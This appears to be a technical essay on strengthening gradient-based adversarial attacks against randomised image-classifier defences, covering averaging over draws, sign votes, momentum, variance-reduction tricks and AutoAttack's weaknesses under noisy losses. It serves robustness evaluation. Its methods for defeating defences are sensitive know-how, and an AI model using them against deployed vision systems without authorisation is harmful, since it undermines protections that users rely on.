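Under Gaussian noise, the mean is better than the vote. When a slope g is small compared with the noise σ, a single draw has the right sign with probability about 1/2 + 0.4·|g|/σ. The sum of n signs averages about 0.8·n·|g|/σ, with a standard deviation of about √n. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √(2/π), about 0.8, times that of the mean gradient, so the vote needs π/2, about 1.57, times as many draws for the same error rate. With 100 draws, the vote gets the weak slope wrong 21% of the time, compared with 16% for the mean.

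Under heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are more common, a few huge gradients can dominate the mean, but each counts as only one vote. For Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian, the vote needs only about half as many draws as the mean. Cauchy noise has even heavier tails, and the mean of 100 draws varies as widely as a single draw. With Cauchy noise of unit scale centred on a slope of 0.1, the sign of the mean is wrong 47% of the time regardless of the number of draws, while a vote of 100 draws is wrong about 26% of the time.

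Voting can also fail completely. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that extra votes help only if a single draw has the wrong sign less than half the time. Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which a slope is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The mean slope is +4.1, so a single draw has the wrong sign 90% of the time and a vote of ten draws has it 99.8% of the time. The mean of ten draws has the wrong sign only when all ten are negative, which happens 35% of the time.

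This kind of skew is plausible in attacks on cross-entropy, where one unconfident draw can have a far larger gradient than nine confident ones. Bernstein and colleagues found roughly symmetric, single-peaked noise in the training gradients they plotted, but each of those gradients was already an average over 128 or 256 images, while a single draw from a randomised defence is not averaged.

An attacker can also scale each draw's gradient to the same length before averaging. With two classes, this removes the unequal weights that cross-entropy gives the draws, so ten draws count about equally even when one would otherwise get 92% of the weight. The result is a biased estimate of the mean cross-entropy gradient and is closer to the gradient of the mean margin.

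### Measuring how much the draws disagree

The number of draws a step needs depends on how much the gradient varies from draw to draw, which an evaluator can measure before running an attack. One measure is the variance per dimension, which is the variance of each pixel's slope across draws, averaged over pixels. It is meaningful only relative to the squared mean slope, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the variance by 100 without changing the sign of any slope.

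Cosine similarity avoids this problem. It is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the 3,072-value example, two single-draw gradients have a cosine of only about 0.01, although their average direction is well worth following.

If c is the average cosine between pairs of draws, and the gradients have similar lengths, then two independent means of n draws each have a cosine of about

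r = n·c / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

The cosine between one such mean and the exact average gradient is about √r. To raise this cosine to 0.9, an attacker needs about 6 draws when c is 0.4 and about 420 when c is 0.01.

The share of matching signs, the fraction of pixels on which two draws agree, relates most directly to a sign step. Pure noise gives 50%, and the weak slope in the example gives 50.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues measured a sign variance of 0.97 for mean cross-entropy, which corresponds to 51.5%.

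### Training a network to scatter its gradients

A defence can be trained to make these measures worse. *GradDiv* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2021) added a penalty for similar gradients to the training of Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained Bayesian network. Each training step computed three gradients per image, each from a different sample of the weights. One version penalised the average cosine between these gradients, another penalised an estimate of how tightly they cluster around one direction, and a third rewarded the volume they span.

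Lee and colleagues proved that a small step of size α can raise the expected loss by at most about α·M·ρ, where M is the largest gradient length and ρ is the mean resultant length. To compute ρ, one scales every gradient to length 1, averages them and measures the length of the result, which is 1 if the gradients all point the same way and 0 if they cancel.

Scatter therefore makes the average gradient harder to estimate, which an attacker can fix by taking more draws. It also makes the average gradient shorter, so even an attacker who knows it exactly gains less per step.

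On one MNIST image, the penalty reduced ρ from 0.64 to 0.15, measured from 100 gradients. These values imply average cosines of about 0.40 and 0.013. By the formula above, an attacker would need about 6 draws without the penalty and about 330 with it to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the exact average. With the penalty, perturbations made against one sampled network also transferred less well to others, leaving an average accuracy of 75% instead of 24%.

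The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, under PGD with EOT. The limits are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. STL-10 is a set of larger colour photographs.

| Dataset and limit | Network | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adv-BNN | 46.81 | 45.46 | 44.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | with GradDiv | 53.63 | 49.17 | 44.88 |
| STL-10, 0.03 | Adv-BNN | 33.63 | 32.41 | 31.65 |
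| STL-10, 0.03 | with GradDiv | 42.43 | 40.75 | 38.94 |
| MNIST, 0.38 | Adv-BNN | 5.18 | 3.26 | 2.33 |
| MNIST, 0.38 | with GradDiv | 47.24 | 43.07 | 40.05 |

On CIFAR-10, GradDiv's lead shrinks from 6.8 points at 5 draws per step to 3.7 at 10 and 0.4 at 20. Almost all of the apparent benefit at 5 draws came from the attacker's noisy gradient estimate, so an evaluation that used only 5 would have overstated the defence's robustness.

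The lead lasts much better on the other two datasets. With 20 draws, it is still 7.3 points on STL-10 and 37.7 on MNIST. Part of that lead may be real, since a shorter average gradient would protect the network however many draws the attacker takes. But if gradients on other MNIST images scatter as widely as on the one measured, the average of 20 draws has a cosine of only about 0.45 with the exact average gradient.

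Lee and colleagues tried more than 20 draws on MNIST, but the attack on the GradDiv network became weaker, so they reported the 20-draw results as the worst case. They don't explain why it weakened. A more accurate gradient should not make the objective harder to increase, but the attack took only 20 steps, each a quarter of the allowed range, and noise in the gradient may have helped it explore. Without a test of smaller steps or a different objective, this result doesn't establish that 20 draws are enough.

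### Why extra draws help against some defences

*DRIFT* offers the clearest case for more draws. In it, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) put four small trained filters in front of an image classifier and passed each image through one filter chosen at random. They trained the filters to preserve correct classifications while making their gradients differ from one another. They then attacked the defence on ImageNet photographs with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. The classifier was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

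| Largest change per colour value | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

Accuracy falls at every limit as the number of draws increases, and it is still falling at 20 draws, by about 6 points at the two larger limits. Yet the paper's main comparison reports 56.74% for EOT on this model at 4/255, which is close to the five-draw result and 18 points above the 20-draw result. The paper also lists five draws as the setting for its attack combining BPDA and EOT.

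Guesmi and Shafique measure the similarity of two gradients by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which they call gradient consensus. Squaring removes the sign, which shows whether the gradients point in similar or opposing directions. The sign matters because opposite gradients cancel when averaged. Their theory bounds an attack's success by this squared value, but to a first approximation the change in loss is proportional to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, the squared measure therefore understates the effect tenfold.

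Extra draws made no useful difference in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023). The paper's defence runs the image through most of the network without randomness, adds Gaussian noise to the resulting features, and takes a vote over 100 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of ordinary PGD left 54.00% accuracy, while EOT left 54.40% with 10 draws per step and 54.60% with 50 or 100. This difference is too small to show that averaging weakened the attack, since another table in the same paper gives 54.61% for a single run of 100 steps.

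The architecture probably explains the difference. In this defence, every draw shares the same large encoder, and the noise enters just before a final part that usually has one layer. The margin gradient through the mean features is therefore the same on every draw, and only the part through the predicted noise level varies. Addepalli and colleagues also trained the network to give consistent outputs with and without noise, whereas GradDiv and DRIFT penalise agreement between gradients. This explanation is an inference, because Addepalli and colleagues did not report cosines, but a gradient-free attack left 70.40% accuracy, which suggests that the single-draw gradients were informative.

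An attack that barely improves with more draws may still need many more of them. Against the defence in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which randomly refines the image before classifying it, EOT with 10 draws did about as well as with 5. The estimate could be accurate already, or so noisy that far more draws are necessary. If c is 0.0001, for example, the cosine with the exact average is about 0.01 with one draw and still only 0.10 with 100. Comparing two independent means at the same image distinguishes these cases, because the cosine between them is close to 1 if the estimate is accurate and close to 0 if it is too noisy.

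In one *GradDiv* result, extra draws seem to weaken the attack, but the ten-draw figure looks like an outlier or the product of different attack settings. Against Random Self-Ensemble, which adds noise inside the network, PGD left 22.74% accuracy with one fresh draw per step and 39.66% with ten, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy should be lower at this limit than at the slightly smaller limit of 0.03, where other tables in the paper give 28.07% and 22.40%.

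### Choosing draws that cancel

Independent draws can repeat each other by chance, but an attacker who controls the random numbers during the attack can choose draws whose gradient errors tend to cancel. The mean gradient stays unbiased as long as each draw on its own still follows the defence's distribution.

Antithetic draws come in pairs with opposite noise. In the running example, the gradient is w + θ, so the gradients for noise θ and −θ average to exactly w, and two gradient computations remove all the variance.

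Antithetic pairs are less reliable in real networks. Any gradient's dependence on θ splits into an odd part, which changes sign when θ does, and an even part, which doesn't. Averaging the gradients at θ and −θ cancels the odd part but leaves the even part unchanged. If the two parts have variances V_odd and V_even, the mean of an antithetic pair has variance V_even, while the mean of two independent draws has variance (V_odd + V_even)/2, so pairing helps only when V_odd is larger than V_even. If the slope were 0.1 + θ² − 1, for instance, both draws in a pair would give the same slope, and the second would add no information.

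Stratified draws divide the random numbers into equally likely groups and take one draw from each. Suppose a defence blurs or sharpens each image with equal probability, and a pixel's slope is 1.1 after blurring and −0.9 after sharpening, for a mean of 0.1. Two independent draws both land on sharpening a quarter of the time and give the wrong sign, while one draw with blurring and one with sharpening give the mean exactly. If the defence's random setting is continuous, the slope can still vary within each group, so some variance remains. For example, if the slope is 0.1 + θ, with θ spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean of four independent draws has a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.005 for four stratified draws.

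Stratifying would be easy against DRIFT. If the choice among its four filters is its only source of randomness, computing one gradient per filter gives the exact average. Five independent draws take one more gradient computation and miss at least one filter 77% of the time. Stratifying is much harder when a defence adds noise to every pixel, because dividing the range of one pixel's noise leaves the noise in thousands of other pixels just as random.

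Results from other fields are mixed. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) trains a robot controller with several random noise levels per observation. Stratifying the noise levels halved the part of the variation that came from this sampling, and antithetic noise removed another 17%. But in *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026), where the draws are camera views of a 3D scene, antithetic pairs did not measurably reduce variance compared with two independent draws. *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent Using Antithetic Sampling* (2018) looks for training examples whose gradients oppose each other, and notes that comparing every pair at each step is inefficient. Flipping the sign of Gaussian noise avoids that search but doesn't guarantee opposing gradients.

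One search of a preprint archive found no test of antithetic or stratified draws in attacks on stochastic classifiers, which is weak evidence that none exists. An evaluator could test them with little compute by calculating many means from antithetic or stratified draws at one image and comparing their variance with that of means from the same number of independent draws.

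## Momentum and small steps as averaging over time

Gradients are usually similar from one step to the next, so an attack that computes ten gradients at a step and then discards them wastes information. An attacker can carry that information forward with momentum, which adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, or by taking small steps. Small steps need no stored sum because the image itself accumulates many noisy moves.

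### A weighted average of past gradients

Momentum keeps a running vector, called the velocity, and updates it at each step with the new gradient gₜ:

vₜ = β·vₜ₋₁ + gₜ = gₜ + β·gₜ₋₁ + β²·gₜ₋₂ + …

The decay β lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − β), so multiplying the velocity by 1 − β turns it into an average without changing any sign. If the image stood still and each gradient had independent noise of variance σ², the variance of that average would be

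(1 − β)² · σ² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

At a decay of β = 0.9, the variance is σ²/19, so the velocity is as precise as the mean of 19 fresh draws, while the attacker computes only one new gradient per step. But the gradients in the velocity are on average β/(1 − β) = 9 steps old.

| Decay | Equivalent number of fresh draws | Average age in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 |
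| 0.99 | 199 | 99 |

Averaging n draws at each step multiplies the middle column by n. The velocity also takes time to accumulate gradients. Ten steps into an attack with a decay of 0.9, it is equivalent to an average of about 9 draws. Successive velocities share most of their gradients, so a pixel with the wrong sign tends to keep it for several steps, whereas fresh draws at each step would give it a new chance to be right.

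### How age turns into bias

Old gradients describe an image that the attack has since left. Suppose a pixel's slope falls by h for every brightness level the pixel moves up, and the pixel moves up by α levels per step. A gradient from k steps ago then overstates the current slope by h·k·α, and the momentum average overstates it by

bias = h · α · β/(1 − β)

The bias from averaging past gradients is the curvature, h, times the step size times the average age of the gradients in steps. If the slope falls by 0.1 over 8 pixel levels, h is 0.0125. With half-level steps and a decay of 0.9, the gradients are on average 9 steps old, or 4.5 levels back, and the bias is about 0.056. When the pixel reaches the value that maximizes the loss, the velocity still moves it in the same direction, so the attack overshoots. Steps a tenth as long would cut the bias to a tenth. In an image, the slope at one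 pixel also depends on all the other pixels, so h stands for the combined effect of every pixel's movement.

A longer memory lowers the variance but raises the bias. If m = 1/(1 − β) is the length of the memory, the squared error for large m is roughly σ²/(2m) + (h·α·m)², which is smallest when m³ = σ²/(4h²α²). With σ = 1 and the figures above, the best m is about 19, which corresponds to a decay β of about 0.95. If the steps were an eighth as long, the best m would be about 74, with β about 0.987.

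The best decay therefore depends on the noise, the curvature and the step size, and an attacker rarely knows the first two in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues found that higher decay gave faster convergence and a stronger attack on their Imagenette defence. But the results were very sensitive to the exact value, and the best value varied with the dataset and the number and types of image changes.

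### Small steps as a vote

Sign steps average over time even without momentum. Ignoring the perturbation limit, after T steps a pixel has moved by the step size α times the difference between the numbers of plus and minus signs, in the direction of the more frequent sign.

In the running example, the sign of the weak slope is correct in 54% of single draws, so each step moves that coordinate an average of 0.08 step lengths in the right direction. After 1,000 single-draw steps, the coordinate has moved about 80 step lengths, with a spread of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and it is on the correct side of its starting point 99.4% of the time. One sign taken from the mean of about 640 draws would be equally reliable, which matches the earlier result that a vote needs 1.57 times as many draws as a mean.

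The calculation assumes that the slope stays constant and that the coordinate has room to move. A drift of 80 step lengths plus two spreads requires a limit at least 144 step lengths away. With a limit of 8 levels, each step could be at most 0.056 levels, whereas the standard PGD attack on CIFAR-10 takes steps of 2 levels.

### What projection erases

When a pixel is at the edge of its allowed range and the next sign points outward, projection puts it back, so that sign has no effect. The pixel's position is therefore the same whether past signs favoured that side by 4 or by 400, and the next inward sign moves it away from the edge in either case.

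With steps of a quarter of the limit, a pixel that starts at the centre has only nine positions, and a surplus of eight wrong signs carries it from one edge to the other. Such a pixel follows a random walk between two barriers. For the weak slope, each position is 1.17 times as likely in the long run as the one below it, which gives these long-run figures:

| Step size | Steps needed to drift from centre to edge | Time on the correct side | Average position, as a share of the limit |
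|---|---|---|---|
| ε/4 | 50 | 62% | 26% |
| ε/10 | 125 | 83% | 50% |
| ε/40 | 500 | 99.8% | 86% |

The last column also gives the coordinate's actual contribution to the loss as a fraction of its maximum possible contribution. Running the attack for longer does not improve the first row, because old votes stop affecting the image as fast as new ones are added. Smaller steps do improve it, but the attack then takes longer to reach the improved value.

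Measurements on DiffPure, a defence from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), are consistent with this explanation. DiffPure adds noise to the image, removes the noise with a generative model and classifies the result. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports PGD attacks with EOT on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, using the same approximate gradient with three step sizes. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with steps of 0.005 (about a sixth of the limit), 50.12% with steps of 0.010 and 62.93% with steps of 0.025 (about four-fifths of the limit). The comparison supports small steps, but it doesn't show how much projection contributed to the weaker attack at larger steps, because long steps also work badly when the loss surface is curved.

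Momentum has the advantage that it keeps averaging even when the steps are long, because it stores past gradients in the velocity, which projection does not change. At a decay of 0.9, the velocity has the right sign for the weak slope 67% of the time, and a pixel at the edge of its allowed range stays there until enough opposing gradients have accumulated.

### Aggregated momentum

An attacker who cannot tell which decay is best can use several at once. Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Momentum*, designed such a method for training networks. It works as follows:

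1. Choose K decays by the rule βᵢ = 1 − 0.1ⁱ⁻¹. The default of three gives 0, 0.9 and 0.99.
2. Keep one velocity per decay, all starting at zero.
3. At each step, compute one gradient. Multiply each velocity by its own decay and add the same gradient to all of them.
4. Move along the plain average of the K velocities.

The extra velocities use memory but need no extra gradient computations. In a direction where the gradient is small but steady, a velocity levels off at 1/(1 − β) times that gradient, so the velocities for the three default values of β level off at 1, 10 and 100 times the gradient. The rule spaces these final speeds evenly on a logarithmic scale.

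Most of the weight in the sum of the three velocities comes from the one with a decay of 0.99. The sum is worth about 156 fresh draws and its gradients are 90 steps old on average, compared with 199 draws and 99 steps for a decay of 0.99 alone. It puts more weight on recent gradients, with the last ten getting 15% of the total instead of 10%. The velocities with shorter memories also limit overshooting. When the slope reverses after an overshoot, the velocity with a decay of 0.9 changes direction first and counteracts the one with a decay of 0.99, which is still heading the wrong way. Lucas and colleagues found that on simple quadratic functions, combining velocities in this way damped oscillations quickly, while a single velocity with a decay of 0.999 kept oscillating.

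Sitawarin and colleagues changed one detail of the method for their attack. They average ten draws and take the sign of the result before adding it to the velocities, so a step on which a few pixels have enormous gradients counts no more than any other. The attack doesn't take the sign again before moving, so pixels whose signs agree over time move faster than pixels whose signs keep flipping. This recovers some of the information about magnitude that the sign removed. In the running example, with single draws and the three default decays, the average velocity would settle near 25 for the strong slope and 3 for the weak one.

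### What momentum added to the attack

The optimiser made a large difference on Imagenette. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Loss and gradient | No momentum | Aggregated momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 70.79 | about 23 |
| Margin loss on mean logits, with the skip gradient method | about 51 | 6.34 |

The 48-point drop across the top row overstates the effect of aggregated momentum, because Sitawarin and colleagues fixed the order of transformations within each step in every attack except the 70.79% one. Fixing the order alone lowered that figure to 51.44%, so the fairer comparison is probably from 51% to 23% in the top row and from 51% to 6% in the bottom one, drops of 28 and 45 points. On this reading, the new loss and the skip gradient method gained almost nothing without momentum and 17 points with it, although differences in run length may account for part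 of that.

The full attack used six velocities. Accuracy under attack fell as the number of velocities rose to four and then levelled off, and a wide range of settings beat a single, carefully tuned decay. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to plateau, or over 10,000 gradient computations at ten draws per step.

The long memories probably helped for the reason given above. With the default spacing, six velocities would have decays up to 0.99999. Over 1,000 steps, the velocity with the largest decay is effectively a plain sum of every sign so far. Unless the step size is tiny, this velocity soon grows large enough to push most pixels to the edge of their allowed range in the direction of that sum. Projection then erases nothing important, because the sum is stored in the velocity.

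### A case where momentum hurt

The same paper also contains a contrary result. Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed four techniques from transfer attacks, including the momentum boosting method of Dong and colleagues (2018). *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives the method's update, which divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds the result to the decaying velocity, and steps along the velocity's sign. This division keeps steps with large gradients from dominating the velocity. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for the margin loss on mean logits.

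| Attack | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 80.67 | 66.11 | 58.26 | 70.67 | 62.48 |
| With momentum boosting | 78.51 | 72.66 | 65.28 | 72.47 | 71.06 |

Momentum boosting strengthened the attack by 2 points at 50 steps and weakened it by about 7 points at 200 and 800. In the last two columns, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 8 points without momentum but only 1.4 with it. Extra draws reduce variance, so the attack with momentum was probably limited by something that more draws cannot fix, such as bias from old gradients. Momentum also did the least harm at 5 draws, where reducing noise helped most.

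Averaging over too many past steps would produce this pattern. Researchers who use this method for transfer attacks often set the decay to 1.0, which weights every past gradient equally. At step 800, the gradients would then be 400 steps old on average. If Sitawarin and colleagues kept that setting, the gradients' age might not have mattered at 50 steps but mattered a lot later.

Age cannot be the whole explanation, because six aggregated velocities have long memories too. The aggregated attack also includes velocities with short memories, takes signs before accumulating, and moves inconsistent pixels by less, whereas momentum boosting moves every pixel by a full step each time. Sitawarin and colleagues had also searched for good optimiser settings before choosing aggregated momentum. Their results don't separate the effects of these differences, so advising an attacker to add momentum is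 unsafe unless the attacker also tests the decay and the step size.

### Momentum joined with EOT

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) combines Dong's momentum with EOT in an attack called the momentum iterative method over expectation, or MIME. At each step, the attack averages the gradients of several draws and adds the average to the velocity. The listed settings are 10 steps of a tenth of the limit, 10 draws per step and a decay of 0.5, which takes 100 gradient computations in total.

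They attacked two kinds of CIFAR-10 defence at a limit of 0.031. One was the original Barrage of Random Transforms, including its non-differentiable changes, with 1, 5 or 10 changes per image. The other was Trash is Treasure, which runs an attack on one network to alter the image, then classifies the result with a second network. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The number after MIME is probably the number of draws per step.

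| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD | Momentum, no averaging over draws | MIME-10 | MIME-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage, 1 change | 98.4 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 3.18 | 4.3 |
| Barrage, 5 changes | 95.3 | 47.7 | 39.5 | 15.5 | 8.22 |
| Barrage, 10 changes | 92.5 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| Trash is Treasure, transformer classifier | 90.1 | 68.2 | 52 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Trash is Treasure, convolutional networks | 76.6 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 24.9 | 23.3 |

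MIME was the strongest attack on all five defences. Comparing MIME-10 with the momentum attack that does no averaging isolates the effect of the draws, since both use the same momentum and number of steps, but MIME-10 computes ten times as many gradients. The table has no column for EOT without momentum, so it doesn't show how much momentum contributed. Its contribution was probably modest, since a decay of 0.5 is equivalent to tripling the number of draws once the velocity has built up. MIME-10 therefore had the precision of about 30 draws, and the attack without averaging had that of 3.

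The step size limited both. With ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, a pixel can move from its original value to the limit only if all ten signs agree. This rarely happens when the pixel's gradient is noisy, so part of the allowed change goes unused. More draws make agreement more likely, which may be one reason 50 draws were so much better than 10 against the defence with ten changes. More steps of the same size would have helped too.

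### Correcting past gradients instead of averaging them

Momentum inherits the slopes of earlier images along with their noise reduction. A control variate uses an old gradient to cancel noise without keeping the old slope. Suppose the attacker has spent many draws on an accurate average gradient ḡ at an earlier image x₀. At the current image x, the attacker takes one draw θ and computes its gradient at both images:

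g̃ = ∇L(x, θ) − ∇L(x₀, θ) + ḡ

Over all draws, the second term averages to the exact gradient at x₀. If ḡ is exact, the last two terms cancel on average and g̃ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient at x, however old x₀ is. Its noise comes from the difference between the first two terms. In the running example the gradient is w + θ at every image, so θ cancels and one draw gives w.

In a real network, the noise cancels only partly. If the noise at the two images has variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of g̃ is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Each step computes two gradients, and averaging two fresh draws would give a variance of σ²/2, so the method saves computation only if ρ is above 0.75, which requires x to stay close to x₀. The attacker must also compute ḡ. Any error in ḡ stays the same at every step until the attacker recomputes ḡ, so averaging over those steps does not reduce it. With 100 draws,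 ḡ has the wrong sign for the weak slope 16% of the time.

*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack based on this principle, which comes from a method for training networks. The attacker has several known models. An outer loop computes the gradient of the whole ensemble at the current image. An inner loop then starts from that image. At each step it picks one model at random, computes that model's corrected gradient g̃, adds the result to an inner velocity and takes a sign step. After four inner steps per model, the attack discards the inner image, adds the inner velocity to an outer velocity and takes one outer step.

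With three models, each outer step needs 3 gradients for the ensemble and up to 24 for the inner loop, compared with 3 for an ordinary ensemble attack. The correction is exactly unbiased only when the ensemble's loss is the average of the models' losses. If the ensemble averages logits, its gradient is not the average of the single-model gradients, so the last two terms no longer cancel.

Xiong and colleagues designed the attack to transfer to models that the attacker cannot see, and report that it did this better than ordinary ensemble attacks. Transfer depends on not fitting the known models too closely, which is a different aim from finding the worst image for a defence whose weights and randomness the attacker knows. If a stochastic classifier has only a few possible draws, the attacker can compute ḡ exactly, but could then compute the exact average at every step instead of using this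 method. The method has more to offer when there are many possible draws and the steps are small.

### Rules that read a noisy loss

Some attacks use the value of the loss as well as its gradient, and here noise does harm that averaging over time doesn't repair. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced both AutoAttack and Auto-PGD, the version of PGD at its core. Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit and stops at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

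- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then

After each halving of its step size, Auto-PGD restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. This works well on ordinary classifiers. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed PGD settings on 32 of 43 models.

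On a stochastic classifier, each loss reading has an error of typical size s. If the true loss rises by 0.1s per step, each reading is higher than the last only 53% of the time. For the readings to rise on 75% of steps, the true loss would have to rise by about 0.95s per step. The first condition is therefore met at almost every checkpoint, even when the attack is making steady progress, and the step size ends up at 1/128 of the limit.

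Smaller steps average out noise better, so the early cuts in step size do some good. The restarts do more harm. The highest of the readings from 100 equally good images lies about 2.5s above the true value, so the "best" image is often just one whose reading was raised by noise. Returning to it discards the progress made since, and its inflated reading makes later, better images look worse, which triggers the second condition.

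Auto-PGD has very little momentum. A quarter of each move comes from the previous one, which is equivalent to averaging 1.7 gradient draws. The attack computes this momentum from the difference between two projected images, so projection erases it too. While the step size is twice the perturbation limit, a single gradient sign can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the newest signs largely determine the image.

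The same problem affects rules that restart momentum. Lucas and colleagues discuss one that sets the velocity to zero whenever the training loss rises, and they note that a good restart condition is hard to find when the loss is noisy. An attacker is trying to raise the loss, so the equivalent rule would reset the velocity whenever the loss falls. With the figures above, the loss would appear to fall on 47% of steps, and the velocity would rarely go more than two or three steps without being reset.

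A third such rule is to stop at the first error, as AutoAttack usually does. If a defence labels an image correctly 95% of the time, an attack that checks the label at each of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of encountering an error and stopping too early.

### AutoAttack on stochastic classifiers

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD's step-size cuts and restarts with stopping at the first error. On the Imagenette defence, it left robust accuracy at 85.46% in standard mode and 88.62% in random mode. Sitawarin and colleagues partly separated the effect of early stopping from the rest by counting an image as broken if the classifier got it wrong even once during the attack. In standard mode, which runs four attacks in turn, accuracy by this count was 82.03% after the first attack and 77.34% after the fourth. In random mode, which runs two Auto-PGD attacks with 20 draws each, it was 85.62% after the first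 and 83.83% after the second.

The gap between 77.34% and 85.46% consists of images that fooled the classifier at least once but usually did not on fresh draws. Early stopping can explain that gap but not the 77.34% itself, because the attack never stopped early on those images. Plain EOT with mean cross-entropy left only 70.79%, even averaged over ten fresh evaluations, so something else made AutoAttack weaker than this attack with a fixed step size. The likely causes are AutoAttack's step-size rule and its restarts.

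Studies of purification defences found the same weakness but differ on the cause. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that PGD with EOT generally beat AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and that its lead grew as the defence added noise over more steps. *ADBM* (2024) compared the two attacks using 20 draws each and gradients through the whole defence. PGD was significantly stronger under every type of perturbation limit, and the paper suggests that randomness disrupts AutoAttack's step-size adjustment.

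*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) instead attributes AutoAttack's weaker results to the way its code selects samples. After that code was repaired, AutoAttack performed about as well as PGD with 20 steps of 10 draws. This evidence is more direct than the suggestion in *ADBM*, because the repair changed the result. However, the step-size rule could still be part of the problem. On one purification defence, AutoAttack took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as the PGD attack, which used only 200 gradient computations per image. Since AutoAttack needs far more computation to reach the same accuracy, it may still be losing much of it to misread losses.

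The random mode is not always the better choice against random defences. It was weaker than the standard mode on the Imagenette defence, and *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports a few similar cases on DiffPure. The standard mode has two more attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and that variety can help more than the random mode's extra draws.

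## Dividing a fixed budget between draws and steps

An attacker limited to 1,000 gradient computations per image can take 1,000 steps with one draw each, 100 steps with ten draws each, or a single step with 1,000 draws. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) measures an attack's strength by the product of steps and draws, to compare such splits at the same total number of gradient computations.

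### What the convergence bound implies

Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result by Ghadimi and Lan (2013) on optimisation with noisy gradients. After T steps, the gap between the loss reached and the best possible loss is at most of the order of

1/T + σ/√T

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate, summed over all pixels. The first term would remain even with exact gradients, and the second comes from the noise. Averaging n draws per step replaces σ with σ/√n. If the total budget is B = n·T, the bound becomes

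n/B + σ/√B

The noise term depends only on the budget, because extra draws reduce the noise exactly as much as the steps they replace would have. The first term grows with n, so the bound is smallest with one draw per step, but the difference is often negligible. With σ = 5 and a budget of 1,000, the noise term is 0.16, while the first term is 0.001 with one draw per step, 0.01 with ten and 0.1 with 100.

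These figures are only a rough guide because the bound leaves out constants. The bound also assumes a well-chosen step size and a smooth loss with a single peak, but network losses usually have many peaks. PGD departs further from these assumptions because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

### The running example with 1,000 gradient computations

The weak coordinate of the running example (slope 0.1, noise 1) shows the same near-tie for sign steps. The table gives the chance that this coordinate ends on the wrong side of its starting point, counting a return there as half an error and ignoring the perturbation limit.

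| Steps | Draws per step | Wrong final sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The single step does better because it takes the sign of a mean, while the other splits combine the signs from separate steps by majority vote, which is less efficient. All four error rates are small, so on a linear loss the split hardly affects the final sign.

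### What breaks the tie

Curvature in the loss favours taking more steps with fewer draws each. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is 0.1 at the pixel's original value and falls steadily to −0.1 at the edge of its allowed range. A single step to the edge gains nothing, even with an exact gradient, because the loss falls over the second half of the move by as much as it rose over the first. Several smaller steps can stop near the middle, where the loss is highest.

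Large steps and projection favour using more of the budget on draws at each step. Small steps can average out the randomness over time, but they need room to accumulate, and projection erases whatever goes beyond the limit. For the linear example, the next table compares two splits of the same 1,000 gradient computations, showing the weak coordinate's average contribution to the loss as a share of its maximum.

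| Step size | 1,000 steps, 1 draw | 100 steps, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| ε/4 | 26% | 65% |
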